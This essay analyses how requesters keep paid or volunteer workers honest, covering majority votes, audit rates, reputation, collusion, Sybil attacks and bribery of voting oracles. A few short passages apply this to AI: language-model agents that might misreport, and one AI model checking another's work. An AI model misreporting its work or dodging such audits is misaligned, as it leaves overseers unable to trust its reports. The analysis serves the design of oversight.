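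The vote has to happen at every step. If each worker made 10,000 moves before the answers were compared, only about one attempt in 22,000 would be correct, so a vote would almost never include two correct attempts. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost of the method grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Every move had one right answer that a program could compare exactly, and the instructions included a strategy that always works, so the model didn't have to plan. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. The model also rarely got the same move wrong twice, and in two runs on 10,000 sampled moves it never did. The researchers knew the right moves, so they could measure the error rate beforehand and use it to choose k.

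Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and some moves were much more error-prone than others for no obvious reason. Such moves are a serious problem for long tasks. If just one move in 100,000 were one that the model usually got wrong, a run of this length would contain about ten of them, and waiting for a larger lead would make an error on each more likely. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the instructions between votes so that the same wording doesn't cause the same error each time.

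The paper acknowledges that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle without a language model. Its stated aim was to test whether models could carry out a long series of steps reliably. The experiment shows that they can when the steps are known and easy to check. It is weaker evidence for projects in which workers must also decide what the steps are.

### When to buy another human label

Human labels are often expensive enough that the requester has to consider each one separately. Suppose an image has one label and workers are wrong 10% of the time. One more label can't improve the result, just as a fourth vote doesn't improve on three. Two more reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, so they are worth buying if 7.2% of the cost of an error exceeds the price of two labels, which means an error must cost at least about 28 times as much as a label. The same calculation applies whenever one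 answer leads by a single vote.

If the labels are for training a classifier, the requester could spend the money on labelling new items instead of relabelling old ones. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) compared the two options in *Get Another Label?* and found that repeated labelling improves the classifier only in some cases. It is most useful when labels are unreliable or items are expensive to obtain.

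Suppose each item costs €1 to collect and each label costs 5 cents. With €1,000, the requester can buy 952 items with one label each or 869 items with three. If workers are wrong 20% of the time, choosing three labels reduces the number of items by about 9% but nearly halves the share of wrong labels, from 20% to 10.4%. If the items were free, the same budget would cover 20,000 items with one label each or 6,667 with three, and the larger set might well produce a better classifier.

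Sheng and his co-authors also found that it is usually better to choose which items to relabel than to relabel them all equally. They choose by estimating the probability that an item's majority would change if the requester kept buying labels for it. If every level of agreement is equally likely beforehand, this probability is 31% for a 2–1 vote and 10.5% for a 10–5 vote, so the item with the 2–1 vote should get the next label. The ratio of votes is a poor guide because it is the same in both cases, even though 10–5 is much stronger evidence. They got the best results by also considering how uncertain the classifier was about each item.

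## Paying all workers, only the majority, or only after an audit

Extra labels are worth buying only if workers look at the items they label, and whether they look depends on how the requester pays them and how often it audits their work.

### The game

Fernández Anta and Georgiou, with Miguel Mosteiro, described this choice as a game in 2008 and developed it in later papers. The requester gives one task to an odd number of workers, *n*. Each worker either does the task honestly, at a cost *c* in effort or computing, or shirks at no cost. With probability *p*, the requester audits the answers, pays *b* to each worker who was right and collects a fine *f* from each who was wrong. When it does not audit, it accepts the majority's answer and follows one of three rules:

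- Under *pay-all*, every worker gets b.
- Under *pay-majority*, only workers whose answer matches the majority get b.
- Under *pay-after-audit*, nobody gets anything.

*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Internet-based Master-Worker Computing with Untrusted and Selfish Workers* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2010) added a version of pay-majority in which the requester also fines workers in the minority an amount f, without auditing anyone.

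The game has only two possible answers, the right one and a wrong one that every shirker returns, which gives shirkers the best chance of forming a majority. Under the game's other assumptions, shirkers have practically no chance of guessing the right answer, honest workers never make mistakes, and workers know the pay rule and the audit rate beforehand. Every worker also replies, but *Algorithmic mechanisms for reliable master-worker internet-based computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to workers who may be unavailable and messages that may not arrive.

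Suppose that the fee is €1, reading an invoice takes a contractor 20 cents' worth of effort, and the fine is €1. On an audited task, an honest worker nets 80 cents and a shirker loses €1 under any of the payment rules. On a task without an audit, they earn the following amounts.

| Rule | Honest, in the majority | Honest, in the minority | Shirker, in the majority | Shirker, in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
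| Pay-all | €0.80 | €0.80 | €1 | €1 |
| Pay-majority | €0.80 | −€0.20 | €1 | €0 |
| Pay-majority, fining the minority | €0.80 | −€1.20 | €1 | −€1 |
| Pay-after-audit | −€0.20 | −€0.20 | €0 | €0 |

### What workers do when nobody audits

If the requester never audits, paying all workers makes shirking the best choice whatever the other workers do, because a shirker earns €1 and an honest worker earns 80 cents. Paying only after an audit also fails, because nobody gets paid and an honest worker loses 20 cents.

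Under pay-majority, it is an equilibrium for all workers to be honest, and also for all of them to shirk, as in the earlier example of three contractors. With these amounts, a worker would be €0.80 worse off shirking alone and €1.20 worse off being honest alone.

Suppose a contractor thinks each of the other two will shirk with probability q. An honest contractor ends up in the minority only if both others shirk, and so earns 1 − q² − 0.2 on average. A shirker ends up in the minority only if both others are honest, and so earns 1 − (1 − q)² on average. These amounts are equal when q is 40%, so honesty pays better if q is lower and shirking pays better if it is higher. In general, the tipping point for three workers is (1 − c/b)/2, which is below one half if the work costs anything.

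In a third equilibrium, each worker shirks exactly 40% of the time and the majority is wrong on 35.2% of tasks. This equilibrium is unstable, because a worker who expects the others to shirk slightly more often will always shirk, and one who expects them to shirk slightly less often will always be honest.

### How often the requester has to audit

To be sure of honest work, the requester has to rule out the equilibrium in which everyone shirks. That means auditing often enough that a worker does better by being honest even when all the others shirk.

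If there is an audit, an honest worker ends up €1.80 ahead of a shirker (b + f − c). If there is no audit and the others have shirked, the honest worker ends up behind. The shortfall is only the 20 cents of effort under pay-all or pay-after-audit, but €1.20 under pay-majority, because the honest worker also misses the fee. It rises to €2.20 if the requester fines the minority as well. An honest worker does better on average than a shirker if the probability of an audit, p, times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the shortfall. Under pay-majority, this requires 1.8p > 1.2(1 − p), or p > 40%.

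The same calculation gives the other audit rates, each of which the requester has to exceed slightly.

| Rule | Audit rate | With a €1 fine | With no fine | With a €9 fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-all or pay-after-audit | c/(b + f) | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Pay-majority | (b + c)/(f + 2b) | 40% | 60% | 10.9% |
| Pay-majority, fining the minority | (b + c + f)/(2b + 2f) | 55% | 60% | 51% |

Above these rates, honesty is the only equilibrium, and it is each worker's best choice whatever the others do.

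Rewarding agreement increases the need for audits because shirkers agree by returning the same made-up total. A contractor who opens the file when the others shirk spends the effort and also loses the fee, so the audits have to make up for both. Fining the minority adds the fine to those losses. Larger fines then barely deter shirking, because without an audit the fine falls on honest workers whenever shirkers outnumber them. However large the fine, this version needs audits on more than half of the tasks.

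Raising the fee can also increase the auditing that pay-majority requires. If the fee doubles to €2, the required audit rate for pay-all falls from 10% to 6.7%, because workers have more to lose by failing an audit. For pay-majority, it rises from 40% to 44%, because joint shirking also becomes more profitable. The pay-majority rate rises with the fee whenever the fine is more than twice the cost of the work.

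### When most workers are honest anyway

The 40% rate applies when every worker responds only to money. The 2010 paper by Fernández Anta and colleagues also allows for workers who always do the task properly, whatever it pays, and malicious workers who always return the wrong answer. Each worker belongs to one of the three types with a known probability.

Suppose there are three workers, no malicious ones and no audits, and each worker is reliably honest with probability 60% and otherwise self-interested. Consider a self-interested worker who fears that every other self-interested worker will shirk. An honest answer is in the majority unless both other workers shirk, so it has an 84% chance of earning the fee and averages 64 cents after the cost of the work. A made-up answer also averages 64 cents, because it is in the majority unless both other workers are honest. If slightly more than 60%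 of workers are reliably honest, honesty is the better choice even in this worst case, so pay-majority needs no audits. With nine workers, the required share falls to about 55%, because the majority in a larger group is more likely to follow the more common type.

Paying all workers never has this effect. With the same 60% of reliably honest workers and no audits, the other 40% all shirk because they are paid either way. The majority is then wrong 35.2% of the time.

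For three workers, these are the audit rates that leave honesty as the self-interested workers' only equilibrium.

| Reliably honest workers | Pay-all or pay-after-audit | Pay-majority | Pay-majority, fining the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 30.8% | 43.8% |
| 40% | 10% | 18.2% | 25% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

When exactly half of the workers are reliably honest, all the rules need the same audit rate, for any odd number of workers. Rewarding agreement lowers the required rate when more than half are reliably honest, because a worker who wants to match the majority should then expect it to be right, and raises the rate when fewer than half are.

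It is hard to know whether more than half of the workers are reliably honest. *Rationally Analyzing Shelby* (2025), which concerns networks that pay strangers to store data, criticises earlier work for assuming a "naively honest" majority without explaining why self-interested participants would behave that way. If a requester stops auditing, believing that 65% of its workers are reliably honest when the true share is 50%, the self-interested half may all shirk, and a majority vote of three workers would then be wrong half the time. The requester could estimate the share by telling workers that their pay does not depend on their answers and including some tasks whose answers it knows. Workers who still do those tasks properly are probably honest for reasons other than money.

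The 2010 paper states that pay-majority needs no audits for volunteers, who lose practically nothing by doing the task. Its own formula gives this result only if at least half of the workers are reliably honest. If none are, the required audit rate is b/(f + 2b), or one third in the example. A volunteer gains nothing by being the only one to shirk, but a volunteer who does the task properly gets no credit if the others return the same fake result. This correction matters for systems such as BOINC, which give credit for matching results.

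If a requester can tolerate some errors, it may not need to influence how workers behave. When three workers are drawn at random from a pool in which about 94% are reliably honest, the majority is wrong only 1% of the time, even if everyone else in the pool shirks.

Malicious workers have the opposite effect, because no pay rule will change what they do. Suppose 10% of workers are malicious, the rest are self-interested, and the requester will accept wrong answers on at most 1% of tasks. Even if every self-interested worker is honest, malicious workers will be the majority in 2.8% of groups of three. The procedure in the 2010 paper then sets the audit rate at 99%, on the assumption that all the self-interested workers might shirk. This seems excessive. An audit rate of 64.3% is well above the 40% that makes honesty the best choice for self-interested workers under pay-majority, and it would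 cut the share of wrong answers from 2.8% to 1% if audits supply the right answer.

### If made-up answers differ

The case against paying only the majority depends heavily on the assumption that all shirkers return the same wrong answer. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Crowdsourcing Computation under Collusion*, acknowledge that shirkers who return different answers are less likely to form a majority. For example, three contractors who each invent an invoice total will almost never match, so they will earn almost nothing if the requester pays nobody when there is no majority.

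Let m be the probability that a shirker ends up in the majority when everyone shirks. An honest worker among shirkers then gives up an average of mb + c on an unaudited task, and the audit rate for pay-majority becomes

(mb + c)/(b + f + mb)

This is the original 40% when m is 1 and falls to 10%, the same as for pay-all, when m is 0. If three shirkers each choose at random from ten plausible totals, m is 19% and the audit rate is 17.8%.

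When shirkers' answers are scattered, everyone shirking is still an equilibrium without audits, because a single honest answer would match no other. But shirking together now earns the workers nothing, compared with 80 cents each if they are all honest. The tipping point for three workers rises from 40% to 89%, so a contractor does better to read the invoice unless the other two are very likely to skip it.

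An obvious default answer removes this protection. If the supplier usually charges the same amount, shirkers can match each other without communicating by reporting last month's total, so m returns to 1 and shirking earns full payment. Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues warn in a technical report on paying untrusted contractors for computing that selfish contractors can exploit tasks on which some outputs are more likely than others.

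A default answer that is often right weakens every pay rule, because audits miss many workers who give it without checking. Suppose workers check whether an invoice is a duplicate, and 90% of invoices are not. A worker who always answers "no" fails only one audit in ten. If the default is right with probability r, pay-all needs an audit rate above c/((1 − r)(b + f)). Here that is 100%, so even auditing every task would leave workers no better off for checking. The audit rate needed for pay-majority reaches 100% at the same value of r. With a €9 fine, the rate for pay-all falls to 20%.

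Two other assumptions matter less for pay-all. If honest workers err 10% of the time, the required audit rate rises only from 10% to 11.1%, although the requester will sometimes fine people who did the work. Audits may also miss wrong answers. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets a similar condition for language-model agents that might misreport, but uses the overall probability of detection, which combines the chance of an audit with the chance that it finds the problem. If audits catch only half of made-up answers, the requester has to audit 20% of tasks for the same 10% chance of detection.

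### Whether workers would settle on honesty

Under pay-majority, all workers being honest is an equilibrium even without audits. The 40% audit rate is needed only because the requester wants to rule out every other equilibrium. Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, acknowledge that one could allow several equilibria by making further assumptions about how workers choose among them, but they require a single one because their priority is a correct result.

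This may be too strict when workers are strangers. Three contractors who have never met need a way to settle on the same figure, and the total printed on the invoice is both the obvious choice and the one they were instructed to report. To shirk together, they would need another figure that each expects the others to report, such as a default answer, so honesty is more likely when there is no default.

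If audits are rare, however, workers earn more when they all shirk than when they are all honest. Without audits, they earn €1 each if they all shirk and 80 cents if they are all honest. With audits at rate p, joint shirking earns each worker b − p(b + f) on average, or 1 − 2p in the example, which falls below 80 cents when p exceeds 10%. When p is between 10% and 40%, pay-majority still has two equilibria, but the honest one is better for every worker.

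Audits also raise the tipping point. With three workers and an audit rate of 10%, a worker does best to be honest if each of the others shirks less than 50% of the time. At an audit rate of 20%, the tipping point is 62.5%. A requester that audits 20% of tasks could reasonably expect honest work under pay-majority, even though in theory it would need twice as many audits.

However, these arguments give the requester little reason to choose pay-majority if it can audit at a rate above 10%. Above that rate, pay-all already makes honesty each worker's best choice whatever the others do, and it pays honest workers the same amount. Pay-majority can save money only below 10%, where workers would earn more by shirking together. It is most useful when the requester can hardly audit at all, because it is then the only one of these rules that gives workers any reason to be honest.

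The 2015 paper by Fernández Anta and colleagues tested the single-equilibrium requirement with simulations. Groups of 3, 9 and 27 workers played under pay-majority, with fees from 0.1 to 2, fines up to 20, and a cost of 0.1 for doing the task. An audit cost the requester 100, the same as accepting a wrong answer. In one set of runs, the requester audited often enough to make honesty the only equilibrium. In the others, it audited less often, and workers shirked with some probability. For most combinations of fees and fines, both the requester and the workers did better with the higher audit rate, including when some workers secretly colluded. Only the higher rate guaranteed a correct answer for every combination.

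At the lower audit rates, everyone being honest was also an equilibrium, but the simulations used only equilibria in which workers shirk some of the time. They are good evidence that a requester should avoid such mixed behaviour, but they provide no evidence about whether real workers would choose honesty by themselves or how often they would behave this way.

### What each rule costs

When all workers are honest, pay-all and pay-majority cost the same in fees, because everyone agrees and gets paid. If no workers are reliably honest, pay-majority needs more audits, so Fernández Anta and Georgiou concluded in 2008 that a requester hiring contractors would never prefer it.

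Pay-after-audit saves on fees because the requester pays only for the tasks it audits. An audit rate just above 10% would make honesty better than shirking, but an honest worker would then earn about 10 cents per task on average for work that costs them 20 cents, and would refuse the job. To attract workers, the requester has to audit more than c/b of the tasks, which is 20% here. The costs per task for three workers are as follows.

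| Rule | Audit rate | Average fees | Total if an audit costs €5 | Total if an audit costs €50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-all | 10% | €3 | €3.50 | €8 |
| Pay-majority | 40% | €3 | €5 | €23 |
| Pay-majority, fining the minority | 55% | €3 | €5.75 | €30.50 |
| Pay-after-audit | 20% | €0.60 | €1.60 | €10.60 |

In the 2010 version of the game, the requester audits a task by doing it itself. If doing a task costs the requester €5, pay-majority is no cheaper than having the requester do every task without workers.

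Pay-after-audit saves €2.40 in fees compared with pay-all but requires an audit on an extra tenth of the tasks. It is therefore cheaper if an audit costs less than €24. The 2013 paper by Fernández Anta and colleagues gives the general limit as

nb(b/c − 1)(b/f + 1)

Larger fines reduce the need for audits only under pay-all, because the audit rate under pay-after-audit must be high enough to attract workers. If there were no limit on the fine, pay-all would need almost no audits, and pay-after-audit would be cheaper only if an audit cost less than €12.

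These comparisons hold the fee fixed. A requester that can choose the fee could promise €10 for each correct answer it audits, and audit one task in fifty. Workers would still break even on average, and if each audit cost €5, the total would fall to 70 cents per task. The 2013 paper likewise finds that pay-after-audit with a high enough fee can be the best arrangement. But the 70-cent figure assumes that workers care only about their average pay. A contractor would have about a 36% chance of reading 50 invoices without earning anything, so many might refuse or ask for more than the 20 cents their effort costs.

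Using a single worker would cost the least, as in the volunteer case, because the game doesn't include honest mistakes. A requester that keeps several workers to catch such mistakes must also decide how to treat those who disagree.

### An honest worker among shirkers

Suppose two contractors send in last month's total and the third reads the invoice. If there is an audit, the third earns 80 cents under every rule. If there isn't, the third still earns 80 cents under pay-all, but loses 20 cents under pay-majority or pay-after-audit, and €1.20 under the version that fines the minority.

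At the audit rates used to compare costs, the honest contractor earns an average of 80 cents under pay-all, 20 cents under pay-majority and nothing under pay-after-audit, counting both audited and unaudited tasks. If the requester fines the minority, the contractor loses an average of 10 cents. The other rules in the 2010 paper impose no fines without an audit because of the risk of punishing honest workers. According to the paper, rules that depend on the majority are sensible when a majority of honest answers is reasonably likely.

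This situation does not arise in the game once the requester audits enough, because every worker is then honest. But real workers can also end up in the minority when the others make an honest mistake. On the creased invoice, two contractors may misread 4,810 as 4,310, and pay-majority then withholds the fee from the only one who read it correctly. A careful contractor who notices the crease, and guesses that the others won't, earns more by reporting 4,310. Pay-majority can therefore reward a wrong answer even from someone who has done the work, which pay-all does not do. An audit would reveal who was right.

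### Whether workers believe the audit rate

The calculated rates work only if workers believe the requester will keep auditing. Once everyone is honest, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so the requester is better off skipping it. Workers who expect this will start to shirk. Fernández Anta and Georgiou found that if the requester is also a player in the game and chooses whether to audit, honesty cannot be the only equilibrium unless audits are free.

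With one worker under pay-all, in equilibrium the worker sometimes shirks and the requester sometimes audits. Suppose an audit costs €5 and saves the requester €20 when the worker has shirked, €19 in damage from the wrong answer and €1 in pay. The requester is indifferent about auditing when the worker shirks 25% of the time, and the worker is indifferent about shirking when the requester audits 10% of the time. If the fine for being caught shirking rises from €1 to €3, the audit rate falls to 5%, but the worker still shirks 25% of the time because the shirking rate depends only on the requester's costs.

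*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties" and applies the same reasoning to one AI model that checks another's work. It also cites laboratory experiments with people, in which higher penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts. Heavier fines may therefore deter some shirking even when the requester can stop auditing. A more dependable remedy is to require audits, for example by choosing the tasks to be audited in a public lottery held after the answers arrive.

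## Audits, reputation and collusion

### One worker or several

If workers care only about money and never make honest mistakes, the cheapest arrangement is to hire one worker and audit at random. Fernández Anta and colleagues proved this in a 2013 paper for a requester who chooses the number of workers while the fee and the fine stay fixed. Under pay-all and pay-after-audit, the audit rate that keeps workers honest is the same for one worker as for nine. When all the workers are honest, the extra ones collect fees for giving the same answer as the first.

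With one worker and the earlier amounts (a €1 fee, 20 cents of effort and a €1 fine), pay-after-audit requires auditing just over 20% of tasks and costs about 20 cents per task in fees. Pay-all requires auditing just over 10% and costs €1 per task in fees. The two rules cost the same when an audit costs €8, so the requester should pay only after an audit if audits cost less than that, and always pay if they cost more.

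| Arrangement | Total if an audit costs €5 | Total if an audit costs €50 |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, pay-after-audit | €1.20 | €10.20 |
| One worker, pay-all | €1.50 | €6.00 |
| Three workers, pay-after-audit | €1.60 | €10.60 |
| Three workers, pay-all | €3.50 | €8.00 |

The result no longer holds if a worker can do the task and still get it wrong. Suppose a contractor misreads 10% of invoices and each audit supplies the right total. If the requester audits a tenth of the tasks, 9% of all totals are still wrong. With three contractors who err independently and the same audit rate, a majority vote leaves about 2.5% wrong. Under pay-all, the two extra fees are therefore worth paying if a wrong total costs more than about €31. To reach 2.5% with one contractor, the requester would have to audit 75% of the tasks. At €5 per audit, that would cost more than hiring three contractors.

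Malicious workers undermine the result in the same way. If a tenth of workers are malicious and the rest are honest and accurate, a single worker gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, compared with 2.8% for a majority of three.

### Checking when workers disagree

The 2013 theorem compares only rules under which the requester audits at random, regardless of the answers. A requester can also look at the answers before deciding whether to audit. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) analyses a scheme in which two or more contractors do the same job and the requester checks the result only if their answers differ.

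They first set the fine high enough that shirking earns nothing on average, because the requester rarely knows what the work costs a contractor. If a check catches a made-up answer with probability p, the fine must be (1 − p)/p times the fee, or nine times the fee when p is 10%. Contractors must have enough credit to cover the fine before they get a job, so large fines keep newcomers out.

Giving each job to a second contractor can raise p without random audits. If a quarter of contractors always do the work, a shirker has a 25% chance of being paired with one of them, and a fine of three times the fee is enough. With three contractors per job, the chance rises to 44% and the fine falls to 1.3 times the fee. If only 5% always do the work, the fine with two contractors per job must be 19 times the fee.

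When nobody is reliably honest, joint shirking becomes an equilibrium again, because two matching made-up answers never trigger a check. Belenkiy and colleagues remove this equilibrium with a *bounty*, an extra payment to a contractor whose right answer exposes someone else's wrong one. Suppose a contractor expects the other to send in last month's total. Doing the same earns €1, while reading the invoice earns 80 cents plus the bounty, so any bounty above 20 cents makes reading the better choice. A requester who doesn't know the cost of the work can set the bounty at the full €1 fee to be safe. Reading is also the better choice if the other contractor reads the invoice, because a shirker would then cause a disagreement and pay the fine.

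If both contractors are honest and accurate, they always agree, so the requester pays two fees and never has to audit or pay a bounty. At €2 per task, this is cheaper than one audited worker if an audit costs more than €10. The scheme also catches most honest mistakes. Two contractors who each err independently on 10% of yes-or-no tasks disagree on 18% of tasks and are both wrong on only 1%. However, the scheme then fines people who did the work, since each contractor is the only one wrong on 9% of tasks.

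The bounty has to be larger when contractors can guess a default answer, such as last month's total. If that total is right 90% of the time, a contractor who reads the invoice collects a bounty only on the other 10%, so the bounty has to exceed €2, and the safe amount is €10. A bounty that large makes fraud profitable. Two contractors on the same job could stage a disagreement, with one giving up a €1 fee and paying a €1 fine so that the other can collect €10. To prevent this, the bounty should be no larger than the fee and the fine together. Belenkiy and colleagues keep the bounty small by asking for a short code, computed from every intermediate step of the work, that a contractor who skipped the work could not guess.

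Two contractors who know each other can also agree to shirk. The scheme relies on drawing a new pair at random for every job, so contractors are seldom paired with the same person twice. The requester can also check a random sample of matching answers.

Fines stop malicious contractors only by bankrupting them. If the requester checks 10% of answers and sets the fine at nine times the fee, a contractor who returns only wrong answers breaks even. With a fine of 50 times the fee, the contractor runs out of credit once more than about 20% of the answers are wrong.

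### Lowering the audit rate over time

A requester who gives the same workers many tasks can audit often at first and less often once they have proved reliable. In *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2018) simulated such a requester with nine workers.

1. The requester starts by auditing half of the tasks and giving every worker the same reputation.
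2. When it doesn't audit, it weights each vote by the worker's reputation, accepts the answer with the most weight and pays those who gave it.
3. When it audits, it pays only the workers who were right and updates everyone's reputation.
4. After each audit, it lowers the audit rate if the workers who were wrong hold less than half of the total reputation, and raises it if they hold more. The rate never drops below 1%.

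Each audit changes the rate by at most 5 percentage points, so getting from 50% to 1% takes at least ten audits.

The self-interested workers in the simulation also adjust, each changing its probability of shirking after every task by comparing what it earned with what it expected to earn. With the paper's usual settings, an honest worker who gets paid becomes 8 percentage points less likely to shirk, and a shirker who gets paid becomes 9 points more likely to. An audit that catches a shirker lowers the probability by only 1 point, because these settings include no fine, so the workers learn to be honest mainly by getting paid for honest work.

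If all nine workers were self-interested and began by shirking half the time, the audit rate reached 1% after about 100 tasks, and by then the requester always received the right answer. If they began by always shirking, this took between 120 and 200 tasks. Reputation made little difference in these runs because pay alone was enough to change the workers' behaviour.

Reputation mattered when some workers were malicious, because without it a malicious majority forced the requester to audit every task indefinitely. Christoforou and colleagues compared four ways of calculating reputation, including two modelled on BOINC's current rule and an older one. Three of the rules give the following scores to a worker who passed 18 of 20 audits.

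| Rule | Failed the first two audits | Failed the last two |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: roughly the share of audits passed | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Exponential: halves after every failure and never recovers | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BOINC-style: zero until ten passes in a row, then rises towards 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

Under the exponential rule, one honest worker can eventually outvote eight malicious ones. After four audits, the honest worker still has a reputation of 1, while the malicious workers have 1/16 each, which adds up to 1/2. In the simulations, the number of malicious workers did not affect how long this rule took to cut the audit rate to its minimum.

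Christoforou and colleagues also proved that, under the exponential rule, the system eventually gets the right answer on every task while auditing at the minimum rate. This holds if at least one worker is not malicious and the fee is high enough for every self-interested worker. The proof requires that when two groups of workers both pass an audit, the group with less reputation can't overtake the other. The BOINC-style rule doesn't meet this requirement. For example, one worker might have a long record and a reputation near 1, while eight others have each passed nine audits in a row and still have zero. One more audit gives the eight a combined reputation of 7.2, so they can outvote the reliable worker whenever they shirk together.

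A low audit rate is risky if workers' behavior can change. In one test, five of nine honest workers turned malicious after 500 tasks. All four rules recovered within a few hundred tasks, and the linear rule was the fastest. But at an audit rate of 1%, the first audit comes after 100 tasks on average. If all nine workers had equal reputations, the five would win every vote until then, and the requester would accept about 99 wrong answers. The minimum audit rate should therefore depend on how many consecutive wrong answers the requester can tolerate.

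The simulated workers don't know that the requester keeps reputations, so they never try to exploit them, but real workers might. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) points out that systems based on past performance have trouble with workers who behave well for a long time to gain credibility and then start sabotaging the work.

Reputation can also decide who gets the work. In Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), published in *Internet Computing*, the requester chose five workers for each task from a pool of up to 99, based on their honesty score multiplied by their score for replying on time. Replying on time matters in volunteer computing because half of the computers are available less than 40% of the time. The BOINC-style rule accepted almost no wrong answers while the requester was learning about the workers,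 but it needed at least twice as many audits as the exponential rule. With both rules, the requester also took longer to learn about the workers in a larger pool.

The 2016 paper found that the BOINC-style rule can, paradoxically, work better when malicious workers replace honest ones. In a pool of honest workers where only one is always available, the first five to pass ten audits keep getting all the tasks, because nobody else has any reputation. If the always-available worker isn't among them, all five will sometimes be offline together and the requester will get no answer. If the other workers are malicious, this doesn't happen, because they can never gain a reputation and the always-available worker must end up among the five. A requester can avoid this failure by occasionally giving tasks to workers without a record.

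Workers who meet repeatedly can also discipline one another. In *Multi-round Master-Worker Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and colleagues, 2015), the requester pays the majority and tells the workers after each task how many different answers it received. The fine for each shirker grows with the number of shirkers that an audit catches. If someone breaks an agreement to be honest, the others switch to whatever hurts that worker most, even if it hurts them too. For three workers and the usual amounts, this threat lets the requester audit as few as 6.7% of tasks, instead of the 24% needed if the workers treated each task separately.

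This approach gives the right answer from the first task, but it assumes that workers never make honest mistakes. One misread invoice would look like a broken agreement and could set off the retaliation. Workers who can enforce an agreement to be honest may also be able to enforce an agreement to shirk.

### Secret groups

In the 2013 model by Fernández Anta and colleagues, workers can form groups that the requester doesn't know about. Members of a group always act alike. If they decide to be honest, one of them does the task and the rest copy the answer. If they decide to shirk, they all send the same made-up answer. The requester still pays and fines each member separately.

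Under this model's fines, a group is easier to keep honest than a single worker. Three contractors who share one reading of the invoice save only 20 cents between them by skipping it, but an audit would cost them three fees and three fines. For a group of k workers under pay-all, the audit rate has to exceed

c/(k(b + f))

where c is the cost of the work, b the fee and f the fine. This is 10% for one worker and 3.3% for a group of three. Under pay-majority, the rate falls from 40% to 35.6%. Since the requester doesn't know how large the groups are, it has to plan for workers acting alone, and the rates for separate workers are then high enough for everyone. Fernández Anta and colleagues conclude that this kind of collusion does the requester no harm, because the group merely saves itself some computing.

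That conclusion depends on their assumption that nobody makes honest mistakes. If a contractor misreads 10% of invoices and two others copy the result, the majority is wrong 10% of the time instead of 2.8%, and the requester pays three fees for the accuracy of one worker. The same happens if only two of the three share a reading, for example because they pasted the task into the same chatbot.

Sharing answers also makes larger votes less accurate. If three of nine workers share one reading and the other six work alone, the majority is wrong on about 1.15% of yes-or-no tasks, roughly thirteen times the rate for nine independent workers. Audits at the rate needed to prevent shirking won't reveal the problem, because the group's members obtained their answer honestly and are right as often as anyone else. The requester has to look for workers who make the same mistakes, as when measuring error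 correlation.

### One person posing as many workers

One person can act as a whole colluding group by opening many accounts and posing as a different worker in each, or by taking over other people's computers with a virus. This is called a *Sybil attack*. If one person controls 10% of the accounts on a volunteer project and the server assigns the two copies of each job at random, that person will get both copies 1% of the time. With 30% of the accounts, it happens 9% of the time.

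Requiring each account to post a deposit or build up its own record makes the attack harder. Volunteer projects can make little use of deposits, because their workers have no money at stake. Belenkiy and colleagues describe another way for volunteers' answers to match. Someone released a modified version of the SETI@home program that did no computing and returned bogus results. If many volunteers install the same modified program, they can all return the same wrong answer without ever having been in contact.

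Ordinary voting works well in volunteer computing when errors are unrelated. Silaghi and colleagues cite measurements by Kondo and colleagues in which 35% of computers returned at least one wrong result, but the average error rate was about 0.2%. Accepting a result once two computers agree reduces that to about one error in 100,000. They also report that all the important methods of catching sabotage on such platforms relied on the assumption that workers are independent.

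They calculated what happens without it. Suppose 3.5% of workers are saboteurs, and each tries to sabotage 3.35% of its tasks. If they act independently but happen to return the same wrong answer, a vote among three workers accepts about four wrong results per million. If they can find one another and attack only when they hold a majority, the formula gives about 240 per million, or about 3,600 if they attack at every such opportunity. These saboteurs leave little evidence because they never lose a vote, and when each job has only two copies, no answer disagrees with theirs.

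Silaghi and colleagues therefore send every job to at least three workers and delay the decision until they have many votes to analyse together. They first use the pattern of lost votes to identify workers who fail at random. If any other worker loses a vote, the workers who won it may be colluding, so the server sends the job to more workers. In simulations, the method worked well when most workers were honest. However, it assumes that the saboteurs don't know about it. If they did, they could deliberately lose a few votes to look like faulty computers.

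### Voting oracles

Some blockchains use majority votes to settle questions that determine who receives large sums of money. A program on a blockchain can hold a bet on an election, but it can't access the result, so it relies on a *voting oracle*. People who have deposited tokens vote on the answer, usually with more tokens counting for more votes, and the program uses the majority's answer. The oracle rewards voters in the majority and fines those in the minority.

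This is the rule that pays the majority and fines the minority, which needed audits on more than half of tasks to rule out joint shirking. An oracle of this kind has no auditor, because it is designed to avoid having to trust one. Its designers expect voters to settle on the truth because that is the answer each voter can most easily predict the others will give.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to break this expectation in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015). Suppose each voter earns P for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises to pay P plus a small extra amount, ε, to anyone who votes for the false answer, but only if the false answer loses. If P is €1 and ε is 10 cents, a voter faces these payments.

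| Vote | If most others vote for the truth | If most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | €1 | €0 |
| False answer | €1.10 | €1 |

The false answer pays more in both columns. If all the voters choose it for that reason, it wins, and the briber owes nothing. The briber needs enough money to make the promise believable, €110 for 100 voters, but gets all of it back. Fining the minority €1 would raise the necessary bribe to €2.10 per voter, since the briber would also have to cover the fine, but a successful attack would still cost nothing in the end.

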